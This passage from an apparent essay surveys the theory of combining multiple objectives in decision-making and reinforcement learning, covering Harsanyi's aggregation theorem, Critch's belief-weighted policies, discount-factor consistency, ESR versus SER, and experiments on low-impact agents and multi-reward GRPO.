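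The weights also depend on the scale of each utility function, which is arbitrary. As Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, a sum that represents the overall ranking on one set of scales will generally misrepresent it on another. If the robot's owner starts scoring safety out of 20 instead of 10, she has to halve its weight to keep the robot's behaviour the same.

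The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's weights depend on the particular utility functions that the theorem takes as given. Mongin replied with a version for rules that accept any list of utility functions. If a rule satisfies the expected utility axioms and the Pareto condition for every such list, and ranks any two lotteries using only the individuals' utilities for those two, then the same weights apply to every list. These weights are unique except that we can multiply them all by the same positive number. This result answers Sen's objection about the stability of the weights but does not determine their values, and a designer who uses such a rule must first decide what one unit on each objective means.

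### Fairness and the independence axiom

Peter Diamond raised the best-known objection to Harsanyi's conditions in 1967. In his example, as Epstein and Segal describe it in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (1992), a government has one indivisible good to give to one of two people. It can give the good to the first person or toss a coin. If it considers them equally deserving, independence requires it to be indifferent between these policies. Segal uses a kidney as the good in *Randomization and fairness axioms and objections*. The two utilities add up to 1 whoever gets the kidney, so the expected sum with a coin toss is also 1. Many people still think the coin toss is better because it gives both people a chance.

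*Fairness and risk attitudes* presents the same preference as a violation of State Dominance, the principle that an option cannot be better overall than another if it is no better in any possible outcome. If the coin lands one way, both policies give the good to the first person. If it lands the other way, they give it to different people, but the government considers those results equally good.

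Epstein and Segal drop independence and assume two other conditions. The first is that if society is indifferent between two lotteries, it must also be indifferent between any mixture of them and the mixture with the proportions swapped, such as one third to two thirds and two thirds to one third. Independence already implies this. The second is that if society is indifferent between two lotteries, but some people strictly prefer one and others strictly prefer the other, society must prefer an even mixture to either. Independence rules this out, because it makes an even mixture as good as either lottery. Together with continuity and a strong Pareto condition, these assumptions imply that society ranks lotteries by a quadratic function of people's expected utilities, such as the product of two people's expected utilities. For the robot, the product of average speed and average safety is 0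 for A and C, 16 for B and 25 for the coin flip. This rule has no fixed weights, but it still ranks the coin flip above B.

Harsanyi replied to Diamond in 1975. One difficulty Epstein and Segal discuss is that a government that values coin tosses would seem to have a reason to toss again as soon as the first coin landed, and so would never allocate the good. They answer that the winner and loser no longer have equal claims after a fair toss, so society's later preferences should take account of the chance the loser had.

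They illustrate this with one unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10 to whoever gets it, one unit of money is worth 2, and two units are worth 3. Society maximises the product of two people's expected utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Suppose the first person wins. Following the plan gives utilities of 12 and 2, with a product of 24. Giving both units of money to the loser gives 10 and 3, with a product of 30, so a society that recalculates after the toss will abandon the plan. If it also counts the equally likely result in which the second person would have won, its function becomes *u*₁*u*₂ + 12*u*₁ + 2*u*₂. The plan then scores 172 and the alternative 156, so society keeps to the plan.

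This is a consistent alternative to Harsanyi's theorem, but the reason for adopting it is fairness to people. In an experiment by the economist Alvaro Sandroni and colleagues, a large fraction of participants preferred a random choice to any certain outcome when the result affected somebody else's payoff, whether or not that person knew about the choice. The researchers found little sign of this preference in similar choices that affected nobody else. Diamond's objection therefore has little force when the objectives are only things that one agent values, such as speed and safety, because they can't be treated unfairly. It has more force when the objectives stand for different people, such as customers waiting for deliveries and pedestrians on the pavement.

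Bargaining provides another reason to prefer a lottery. A commenter on the CEV post imagines one agent that wants the universe turned into paperclips and another that wants staples. If they fought, each would have a 30% chance of winning. An AI that leaves neither worse off in expectation than if they fought has to prefer an even lottery to getting either outcome for certain, and no expected utility maximiser has that preference. Another participant suggested tossing a coin to decide which utility function to give the AI. The commenter agreed that this would technically work but objected that the agents would have chosen the lottery themselves, and that the AI's own preferences would not include their compromise.

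### What the utilities measure

Sen and the economist John Weymark questioned whether Harsanyi's utilities measure anything that matters ethically. Harsanyi wanted to support utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being. But the utilities in the theorem come from choices among lotteries, and those choices also reflect attitudes to risk. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare an outcome in which two people have 5 units of well-being each with one in which they have 10 and 0. Total well-being is the same in both, but if utility is the square root of well-being, the equal outcome has the higher sum of utilities.

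The distinction matters for the robot, because its scores may not be utilities either. Suppose each objective's utility is the square root of its score. B has a utility of 2 on speed and 2 on safety, while a coin flip between A and C has an expected utility of about 1.58 on each. B is now better than the coin flip on both objectives, so ex ante Pareto supports the owner who wants B. B also has the highest weighted sum of utilities for any weight on speed between about 0.37 and 0.63.

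The owner can test which case she is in by considering one objective at a time. If only safety mattered and she would prefer a guaranteed score of 4 to a coin flip between 10 and 0, then the utility of 4 is more than halfway from the utility of 0 to that of 10. Averaging the raw scores would then overstate the value of the coin flip.

The exchange rate between the scores in this example varies even though the weights are fixed. At (4, 4), the robot with equal weights gives up about one point of speed for one point of safety. At (9, 1), it would give up about three. Harsanyi's theorem therefore supports fixed weights on utilities, but it supports linear weighting of the scores a designer records only if those scores are themselves utilities.

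Greaves defends Harsanyi against Sen and Weymark. She argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" did not refer to one definite quantity, so there was no exact meaning for Harsanyi to have missed, and that using lotteries to define amounts of well-being is a reasonable way to fix the meaning. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk take this idea from Greaves and illustrate it with boxes in a warehouse. We can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through a door, but "twice the size" could mean twice the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume.

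Who is right matters little to the relocation objection. If the theorem's conditions hold, the agent maximises a weighted sum of utilities, even if those utilities poorly measure how well it meets each objective.

### Whether objectives have the same claim as people

Ex ante Pareto has an ethical justification when it concerns people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe it as an expression of individualism, because it makes the judgement of a society depend only on what is good for its members. If everyone expects to gain from a lottery, the society could not object to it on anyone's behalf. This justification does not apply to speed and safety, which are two aspects of what one owner cares about, and she may also care about how they occur together.

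One of the two coin flips in Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof, for example, gives (10, 10) or (0, 0), so speed and safety are both high or both low. The other gives A or C, so one is high and the other low. Ex ante Pareto requires the robot to treat the two flips as equally good. An owner who values each delivery by its lower score would give the first an expected utility of 5 and the second 0. Rescaling speed or safety cannot remove this disagreement, because a sum cannot represent a benefit that exists only when both scores are high.

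One of the methods Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list for measuring a single person's well-being relies on a similar assumption. It treats well-being as a sum of different goods, such as pleasure and achievement. They point out that this rules out interaction effects between the goods.

Even for people, ex ante Pareto has critics. Greaves cites a paper by Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve whose title advises us to "decide as you would with full information". An owner who ranks B above both A and C could use this advice against the coin flip. If she knew how the coin would land, she would choose B over A on heads and B over C on tails, so it seems odd to abandon B because she does not know the result. Mongin and Pivato (2018) find that principles applied before and after the outcome is known are compatible when probabilities are given, but not under uncertainty, where people's beliefs can differ.

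*A fungibility theorem* offers a reply that does not depend on people's rights. If someone has a list of values and wants more of each, all else being equal, an agent that refuses a Pareto improvement gives up some of every value on the list. This argument is persuasive when the list is complete and each item is valuable whatever happens to the others. The second condition fails for an owner who wants speed only on deliveries that are also safe.

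She could add the lower score as a third objective. The coin flip then has expected scores of (5, 5, 0) and B has (4, 4, 4), so neither is better on everything. A weighted sum with enough weight on the third objective selects B. This restores the theorem's conclusion but makes it nearly trivial, because any utility function is a weighted sum if it can itself be one of the objectives. The theorem restricts an agent's behaviour only if there is some independent reason for the list of objectives and for treating their values as separate.

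### When ex ante Pareto holds only approximately

Real agents are unlikely to satisfy any of these conditions exactly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2026) weakens ex ante Pareto so that the agent may prefer a lottery that is no better on any objective, provided that its utility for that lottery is higher by at most a fixed amount ε. Nascimento proves that the agent satisfies this weaker condition if and only if some weighted sum with nonnegative weights, plus a constant, is always within ε/2 of the agent's utility.

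Suppose that a robot's utility is 8 for A, 5.2 for B and 2 for C. A lottery with a 0.4 chance of A and a 0.6 chance of C averages (4, 6), which matches B on speed and beats it on safety. The lottery's expected utility is only 4.4, so the robot prefers B by 0.8, which is its largest violation of the Pareto condition. The theorem guarantees that some weighted sum is within 0.4 of the robot's utility. One such sum is 0.6 × speed + 2.4, which gives 8.4 for A, 4.8 for B and 2.4 for C.

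The guarantee is much weaker for the robot that takes the lower score. It values B at 4 and the coin flip at 0, so ε is 4, which is the whole range of its utilities. The theorem then guarantees only a function within 2 of the robot's utility, and a constant function equal to 2 for every policy meets that condition. A robot therefore has nearly fixed weights if it violates ex ante Pareto only slightly, but not if it strongly prefers B.

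Nascimento relaxes only the Pareto condition and keeps the expected utility axioms exact. He also cites a 2020 result by McCarthy and colleagues that allows violations of both independence and Pareto. If the agent's preferences are smooth enough, they still resemble a weighted sum for small changes around any given point. For example, suppose an agent maximizes the product of average speed and average safety. When both are near 4, it values a point of speed and a point of safety equally. When speed is near 6 and safety is near 3, it would give up about two points of speed for one of safety.

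## Objectives that carry different beliefs or discount rates

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to outcomes. If the objectives come with different predictions about the world, or discount the future at different rates, an agent that respects all of them may have to change the weights it gives them over time.

### A bet about a cake

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asks what policy two people should give a machine they own together when they disagree about what it will observe. In an example that also appears in *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none, and neither cares what colour it is. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the robot will see a red cake and a 10% chance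 that it will see a green one. Bob's probabilities are the reverse.

Suppose the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by her own probabilities, and Bob expects 27 by his. Splitting the cake would give each of them 20, so both prefer the bet.

A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum after seeing the cake cannot carry out this policy. If Alice's utility has weight *r* and Bob's has weight 1 − *r*, then whatever the cake's colour, giving it all to Alice scores 30*r*, giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*), and splitting it scores 20. The robot therefore gives Alice everything if *r* is above 2/3, gives Bob everything if *r* is below 1/3, and splits the cake if *r* is between the two. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two divisions tie and the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but one person would still expect at most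 20.

### How the weights change

Critch proves that a policy is Pareto-optimal, with each person judging it by their own beliefs, if and only if there are initial weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ such that the robot always maximises:

*w*₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁[*u*₁] + *w*₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂[*u*₂]

P₁(observations) is the probability the first person assigned to the robot's observations so far, given its actions. E₁[*u*₁] is that person's expected utility under their own beliefs. The robot therefore multiplies each person's initial weight by how well that person predicted its observations.

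With equal initial weights, a red cake changes Alice's weight to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1. If we rescale the weights to 0.9 and 0.1, giving Alice the whole cake scores 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. A second observation to which Alice and Bob again assigned probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would make the ratio 81 to 1.

Milder disagreement may not change what the robot does. If Alice and Bob had given a red cake probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the ratio would be 3 to 2. Giving Alice the whole cake would then score only 18, so the robot would split it. Alice and Bob would also have rejected the bet in advance, because each would have expected only 18 from it.

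The proof starts with the geometric argument for policies that allow mixing, which supplies the initial weights. Critch then treats those weights as the probabilities of an imaginary coin toss that the robot cannot see. The coin decides whether the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts, or works as Bob believes and only his counts. A policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it is optimal for this imaginary problem. As the robot makes observations, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the side under which those observations were more likely, and these probabilities are the changing weights. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, observations don't change the probabilities, so the weights stay fixed, as Harsanyi's do.

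In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built an agent of this kind and ran it in FrozenLake, a simple grid world. One principal (a person the agent serves) wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move had a 0.2 chance of sending it to the wrong square.

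On a grid where every move succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. Each success multiplied the first principal's relative weight by 1/0.8 = 1.25, so eight successes multiplied it by about 6. On a slippery grid, the agent's first move went wrong. The first principal had considered this impossible, so its weight fell permanently to 0.

Desai and colleagues also used simulations to estimate how much reward the losing principal would expect at each point. On the grid without slips, the second principal's estimate stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. The researchers worry that a losing party might want to end the cooperation at this stage. The experiment demonstrates the theorem in one small environment, but it doesn't test whether real people would keep to such an agreement.

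The theorem also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In practice, Alice might change her mind if she learned that Bob had seen the cake being made. Critch adds that people may have an incentive to misreport their beliefs.

### Mongin's impossibility result

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, asks whether a group can have expected-utility preferences, with one probability distribution and one utility function, while respecting the Pareto principle. Under weak Pareto conditions and some technical restrictions, the only solutions are dictatorial, and under a strong Pareto condition there are none. Without the restrictions, other solutions may exist if the members' beliefs or utilities are related in certain ways.

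For example, suppose the group gives Alice's and Bob's utilities equal weight. Whatever probability it assigns to a red cake, the bet gives one person 30 and the other 0, for a total of 30. Splitting the cake gives a total of 40, so the group must reject the bet, even though both Alice and Bob prefer it.

Critch's hypothetical example avoids this result because the value of a division depends on which side of the coin is up, whereas in Mongin's setting the group's utility for a division can't depend on whose beliefs are correct.

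The difficulty remains even if the group can leave some options unranked. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, studies people who consider some probability distributions more plausible than others. A planner who follows the Pareto principle must ignore somebody unless everyone shares a most plausible distribution, however similar their beliefs are otherwise. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, add the condition that society may rank one option at least as high as another only if some member does. Society can then respect everyone only if they all share a single probability distribution.

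These results depend on applying the Pareto principle even when people agree for incompatible reasons. Alice and Bob both like the bet, but only because each thinks the other is wrong about the colour. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, argue that society need not endorse such an agreement. They apply the principle only to choices for which people hold identical beliefs, and find that society's utilities are then a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its probabilities a weighted sum of their probabilities. With equal weights on utilities, the robot would split the cake.

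Someone who wants to keep fixed weights can therefore reject the bet. The case for rejecting it is more persuasive when the robot knows more than its owners, since it could use its own probabilities instead of rewarding whichever owner guessed better. But if Alice and Bob are deciding whether to share a robot, their own expectations matter, and both expect to gain from the bet.

### Different discount factors

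A similar problem arises when everyone agrees on the probabilities but the objectives have different discount factors. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that can either work or play at each step. Play earns a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. If the agent adds the two discounted totals with equal weights, its plans have these values:

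| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent's best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But if it weighs the objectives equally again tomorrow, it faces the same table and postpones work for another day. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

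Pitis proves that no fixed weights solve this problem in general. He keeps Harsanyi's original conditions and adds dynamic consistency, which means the agent's preferences today about what to do tomorrow match those it will have tomorrow. He also requires the method of combination to work for any set of objectives and to give each some influence.

The main step of the proof compares two plans that start tomorrow. Suppose they are equally good for play, but one is better for work by 1 unit. Today, that difference is worth only 0.9, and the plans are still equal for play. If the weights are fixed, the agent must therefore discount its combined value by 0.9. If the plans instead differ only for play, it must discount by 0.5. No single discount factor can be both, so a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, cannot represent the combination.

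Pitis fixes this by multiplying each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor after every step. After one step, equal weights become 0.9 for work and 0.5 for play, a ratio of 1.8. Tomorrow, working forever is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned.

If the delivery robot discounted speed by 0.5 per step and safety by 0.9, with equal initial weights, it would at first give up one point of speed for one point of safety. The weight of safety relative to speed would then grow by a factor of 1.8 at every step, so the robot would give up 1.8 points of speed for one point of safety after one step, 3.24 after two, and about 357 after ten.

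To do this, the agent can store one extra number for each objective instead of its whole history. The number records how far that objective's weight has changed. Once these numbers are part of the agent's state, a reward can depend on the current state alone.

Economists have found the same pattern in groups of people. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (Alcalá, 2016) reports a result by Jackson and Yariv for groups whose members have different discount factors and share the same consumption. If the group respects the Pareto principle and adds its members' utilities with constant weights, either one member is a dictator or the group's plans are inconsistent over time. Alcalá derives changing weights from Pareto-optimal decisions about consumption and saving. Each person's next weight is their current weight multiplied by their discount factor and divided by the group's weighted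 average discount factor. With equal weights and factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the average is 0.7 and the next weights are about 0.64 and 0.36, again a ratio of 1.8.

Under this repair, as Pitis discusses, the agent's preferences on the first day determine its behaviour forever, even if later users want something else. One remedy is to reset the weights every *N* steps, so that the agent in the example plays once in each period. Another is to mix some of the original weights, or the weights of current users, back in at each step. Both remedies give up some dynamic consistency.

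### What this means for the relocation objection

Much of the relocation objection still holds, because someone has to choose the initial weights, and these weights, together with the beliefs or discount factors, determine every later trade-off. A utility function over whole histories can also represent the agent's policy. For the cake, one such function is 0.9 × Alice's utility + 0.1 × Bob's if the cake is red, with the weights reversed if it is green. This function makes the value of a division depend on the cake's colour, although neither Alice nor Bob cares about the colour.

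The function is more informative than one that assigns 1 to whatever the agent did. Once we know the initial weights and the predictions, it rules out some behaviour, such as giving Bob the red cake.

But the agent has no constant exchange rate between its objectives. Using Harsanyi's theorem to claim that the hidden objective must be a sum with fixed weights requires also assuming that the objectives share beliefs and a discount factor. The agent also needs the separate rewards, which a sum discards. If a designer adds the rewards for work and play before training and shows the agent only the total for each action, the agent cannot later reduce the weight on play.

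### When one agent's objectives could differ

Different beliefs are most plausible when the objectives belong to different people, companies or countries. They are less plausible for speed and safety, because one owner normally uses the same predictions for both. A robot might still have separately trained speed and safety modules that make different predictions, but Critch's rule would be a poor way to combine them. Suppose the speed module gives a 0.9 probability that a street will be crowded and the safety module gives 0.1. If the street is crowded, the rule cuts safety's relative weight to a ninth of what it was, when there are more pedestrians to protect. The owner would do better to correct the safety module's predictions without changing its weight.

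A single agent can more easily have different discount factors. *Intelligent Autonomous Intersection Management* (2022) describes a learning system for road junctions that gives each objective its own factor, because a single factor would make the combined task either long-term or short-term. *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes separate factors in its definition of a multi-objective problem, but notes that most of the literature assumes they are equal. Pitis considers a household robot that serves a married couple, who may not be equally patient.

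One person may also be unsure how much to discount the future. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (2016) mentions this case, and its example, about two people, uses discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. If an owner thinks these two factors are equally likely to be right and averages the values they give, a reward of 15 tomorrow is worth 0.65 × 15 = 9.75 today, so she prefers 10 today. If both rewards are five days further away, she prefers to wait for the 15.

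A designer should also check whether the objectives need different discount factors. A late parcel annoys a customer today, while an injury can cause harm for years. An owner who discounts all harm at the same rate can account for that difference by counting the later harm in the safety score. She needs separate factors only if she would discount a loss of speed and a loss of safety differently when both occur on the same future day.

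## The defence that it matters where and when objectives are combined

Vamplew et al. and Smith et al. accept that their agents combine the objectives at some point, but defend doing this inside the agent rather than in the reward.

Vamplew and colleagues expect this to let the agent learn policies that no weighted sum would select, get feedback more often, adapt quickly when people's priorities change, and explain its trade-offs.

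All of these rely on information that a combined reward discards. If speed and safety each have a weight of 0.5, a step that scores 3 for speed and 1 for safety gives a reward of 2, and so does a step that scores 1 for speed and 3 for safety. The agent cannot distinguish the two steps by their reward. However, a designer could include the separate scores in what the agent observes and still reward it with one number. The agent can then match some of the gains that it could not match if it saw only the total.

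### Combining before or after averaging

ESR scalarises each run and then averages the results, while SER averages first and then scalarises. The two always agree under linear weighting, but when outcomes depend on chance, they can differ under a nonlinear rule. Suppose the rule takes the lower score, and the delivery robot may toss a fair coin each morning to choose between A and C.

| Option | Average scores | ESR | SER |
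|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| B | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| C | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip between A and C | (5, 5) | 0 | 5 |

An ESR robot chooses B and an SER robot chooses the coin flip. Vamplew and colleagues recommend ESR when the user cares about the result of each run, and SER when the user cares about the average over many runs. ESR is therefore the right choice for pedestrian safety. SER could suit an owner who wants to balance the month's electricity bill against the month's average delivery time.

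If the scores are utilities, the earlier comparison of B with the coin flip shows that each robot violates one of the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem. The ESR robot violates ex ante Pareto, because it prefers B even though the coin flip has the higher average on both objectives. The SER robot violates independence.

The SER robot also needs to keep to its plan after the coin lands. If it recalculates then, it finds that A (on heads) or C (on tails) is worth 0 and B is worth 4, so it switches to B every morning and averages (4, 4) instead of (5, 5).

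Some nonlinear rules avoid both drawbacks. If the utility of each score is its square root, as in the earlier example, an equally weighted sum of these utilities selects B and satisfies all of Harsanyi's conditions. An objector can therefore cite this sum as the kind of scalar objective that the theorem predicts.

Vamplew and colleagues point out that an agent whose designer has already combined the rewards can pursue only ESR. For the robot's single choice, rewards of 0 for A, 4 for B and 0 for C reproduce the ESR column of the table. No set of rewards reproduces the SER column, because the expected reward of the coin flip is the average of the rewards for A and C and so cannot be higher than both.

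### Which tasks a scalar reward can express

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general version of this result. They define a task as a ranking of all the policies in an environment, and consider rankings that depend on each policy's average return on each objective. A scalar reward that depends only on the current state and action can reproduce such a ranking only if the ranking comes from a linear weighting of the objectives.

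They apply the theorem to four nonlinear rules:

- Maximise the most important objective, and use the others in order to settle ties.
- Maximise the lowest average return.
- Maximise the number of objectives that reach their thresholds.
- Bring one objective up to a threshold, then maximise another.

None of these has an equivalent scalar reward except in trivial cases. For example, "maximise the lowest" has one if the same objective is lowest under every policy, because the others then never matter.

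Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to Harsanyi's, which covers every lottery over a finite set of outcomes. Theirs covers only the lotteries that some policy can produce in the environment, but it allows infinitely many possible histories.

They also prove that a reward cannot always capture a designer's attitude to risk. Suppose a designer wants a cautious agent, and so wants its return to be the logarithm of the return from some original reward. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, no reward on states and actions does this for every possible history. The same is true of every other nonlinear transformation that preserves the order of the returns. The square-root rule can therefore serve as a simple reward when the robot makes one choice, but not when its scores build up over many steps.

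The theorem depends on the definition of a task. As the reward of +1 and −1 showed, a designer can always make a single policy optimal if that policy specifies one action in each state. Skalse and Abate chose a stricter definition, a full ranking of policies. Training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce. This is a good reason for the stricter definition, but it means the theorem does not show that a scalar-reward agent cannot behave like a given multi-objective agent.

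Algorithms can learn some of these tasks directly from separate rewards. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents a family of algorithms for the first rule in the list and proves that they converge to the right policies. They can be used to put safety constraints ahead of the agent's main task.

### Agents that need to know their scores so far

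Under a nonlinear rule, the best action can depend on what the agent has already earned. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives a small example. An agent earns (4, 0) or (0, 4) at its first step, with equal probability. At its second step, it chooses which objective to earn 4 on. The utility of a run is the lower of the two totals.

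An agent that has a record of what it earned first can choose the other objective and finish with (4, 4) every time, so its ESR is 4. An agent that acts only on its current state will choose wrongly half the time, and the lower of its two totals will then be 0, so its ESR is 2.

The usual repair is to let the agent observe its running totals as part of what researchers call an augmented state. Vamplew and Foale point out, as earlier work had not, that the agent then needs those totals to select its actions, so someone has to keep supplying its rewards after deployment, even if it has stopped learning. An ordinary scalar-reward agent with a fixed policy doesn't need rewards after deployment.

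This requirement is easy to meet in a video game or in online trading, where the same software can calculate rewards before and after deployment. It is harder to meet for physical robots. Researchers who train robots to fold clothes or open doors may use thermal cameras and motion-capture sensors to calculate the rewards, but a customer's home has neither. The delivery robot would have the same problem if its safety score came from cameras on a test track.

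Vamplew and Foale suggest training a reward model to predict rewards from what the robot can observe. This is easier than learning a reward from people's preferences, because the model can learn from the true rewards collected during training. But when the rewards are random, the model can predict only an average. In their example, it would predict (2, 2) after the first step, and the agent would again have to guess.

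They then add a safer route that always finishes with (3, 3). With access to the true rewards, the agent should take the original route and get 4. If it uses the same policy with the reward model, it averages 2. If it had used the reward model throughout training, it would have learned to take the safer route and get 3. A designer who knows that the true rewards will be unavailable later should therefore train the agent without them from the start.

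The need to track past rewards comes from the nonlinear rule, although Vamplew and Foale present it as a difference between multi-objective and ordinary reinforcement learning. A scalar-reward agent that earns a point whenever the lower of its two totals rises also has to track both totals. This need disappears under linear weighting. It also disappears if the environment is fully deterministic, or if rewards arrive only on the last step, because the current state then determines what the agent has earned so far.

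### Feedback, new weights and explanations

The second claimed gain is more frequent feedback. Suppose a delivery counts as safe only if its total safety score is at least 4 at the end. The total could reach 4 and then fall after a near miss, so a designer who combines the objectives in advance may have to withhold the reward until the delivery is over. Vamplew and colleagues argue that such sparse rewards slow down learning. A multi-objective agent instead gets its speed and safety scores at every step.

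A scalar-reward agent can match part of this if the designer rewards it at each step with the change in utility, such as one point each time the lower total rises. If a robot takes four fast steps and then four careful ones, its rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. This is better than a single reward at the end, but the robot still gets no immediate credit for the fast steps. An agent with separate scores sees progress on one of the objectives at every step.

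Quick re-weighting is harder for a single-objective agent to match. An agent that has learned only from a combined reward has to learn a new policy when the weights change. It may keep its knowledge of how its actions affect the world, but it still has to observe the new reward many times, and it performs worse in the meantime. A multi-objective agent can prepare for the change. Vamplew and colleagues describe an algorithm that feeds the weights into a single neural network as an extra input, so experience under one set of weights also improves the agent's policies for others.

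An agent needs more than separate estimates to change its behaviour when the weights change. A robot that has practised only policy A can recalculate A's value under any weights, but it can't switch to B or C unless it has learned them too. A designer could also train a separate scalar-reward agent for each set of weights, though this would take more training, or train one scalar-reward agent that observes the current weights. Both methods require the designer to record the separate scores, even if the agent never sees them.

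An agent with only one reward can have the same benefit. Vamplew and colleagues consider a mining company that might break its supply contracts by putting most of its workers on risky exploration. The reward is the amount of material mined. The utility function converts this into money and, if the company breaks its contracts, subtracts the penalty and the estimated harm to its reputation. Nobody knows how large that harm would be, so the agent learns a policy for each of several estimates, and the managers choose among the policies later. This flexibility comes from separating the record of what happened from the judgement of what it is worth, and having several objectives is one way to do that.

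A multi-objective agent could explain its choice by reporting that going left takes a few seconds longer than going right but halves the risk of a collision. A scalar-reward agent can't work this out from its reward. A designer with access to the separate scores could train extra predictors of delay and collision risk and attach them to a scalar-reward agent. These might be just as accurate, but the agent wouldn't use them to choose, whereas the multi-objective agent reports the estimates it used.

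Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that multi-objective learning usually takes more computation than single-objective learning, and that the difference grows with the number of objectives. They also acknowledge that its algorithms are less refined, because the field accounts for less than 1% of research on reinforcement learning.

### Experiments on side effects

*Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2021) tested whether agents could complete a task without disturbing their surroundings. Each multi-objective agent received one reward for the task and another based on its impact on the environment. The researchers compared these agents with a scalar-reward agent, scoring them all on a performance measure that represented what a designer would really want and that no agent could see.

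Vamplew and colleagues report that, on some of these problems, tuning the scalar-reward agents to find a safe policy was much harder and slower. The experiments also showed that nonlinear selection can go wrong when estimates are noisy. If the robot has to discard every policy with a safety score below 3, it will reject a policy whose true score is 3.1 but whose estimated score is 2.9. Under linear weighting, the same error would change the policy's total only slightly.

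Later experiments used four small grid worlds from this work. In two, the agent carries bottles to a destination and sometimes drops one. Dropped bottles break in one of these worlds, and the agent can pick them up in the other. In the third, the shortest route passes through doors that the agent should close behind it. In the fourth, the agent has to move a box out of its way without pushing it into a corner, where the box would be stuck.

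The researchers trained each agent for 5,000 episodes, tested it for another 100, and repeated the whole procedure 100 times. They compared three ways of combining the objectives:

- Linear weighting, with equal weights.
- A threshold rule, which brings safety up to a set level before it considers the task.
- Soft maximin, which adds the objectives after transforming each one so that losses count for more than gains. Gains follow a logarithm, and losses grow exponentially.

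They also repeated the tests with either the safety rewards or the task rewards multiplied or divided by 10 and by 100. The table gives average scores on the hidden performance measure after training.

| Task | Linear, equal weights | Linear, safety × 100 | Soft maximin | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 27.4 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 43.7 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 43.6 |
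| Doors | 25.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Moving a box | −4.0 | 40.0 | 4.4 | 40.0 |

With equal weights, the linear agent did worse than the threshold rule on three of the four tasks. But multiplying the safety reward by 100 made it match the threshold rule on all four. Good linear weights therefore existed, but the designer had to find them. Multiplying by 10 was enough for the doors but not for the box.

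This linear agent kept a separate estimate for each objective and added them up. It is still a fair substitute for a scalar-reward agent because, under linear weighting, the separate values add up to the value of the total reward.

The nonlinear rules also depended on the scale of the rewards. When the researchers divided the safety reward by 100, all three agents scored 25 on the doors task and −4 on the box task. On breakable bottles, soft maximin fell to 7.0, while linear weighting scored 26.4.

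Soft maximin had a clearer advantage during training, which matters if an agent has to learn in the real world. On breakable bottles, its average score while learning was 6.5, compared with 1.5 for equal linear weights and 1.8 for the threshold rule. Agents using the threshold rule sometimes stopped making progress because their random exploration made every way of finishing the task seem too risky.

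In a separate test, agents had to keep up their supplies of food and drink, which were in different places. The linear agent stayed with one of the two to avoid the penalty for moving between them. The soft maximin agent collected both. The shape of the rule affected what the agent did, much as in the choice between A and B.

### Language models trained on several rewards

Developers often train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm scores each one. It then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each response. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up before calculating the advantage.

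*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding rewards together before normalising them can hide differences between responses. Suppose a model writes two responses, and each can earn one point for being correct and one for using the right format. If the first earns nothing and the second earns one point, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. The advantages are the same if the second earns both points, so training encourages a fully successful response no more than a partly successful one.

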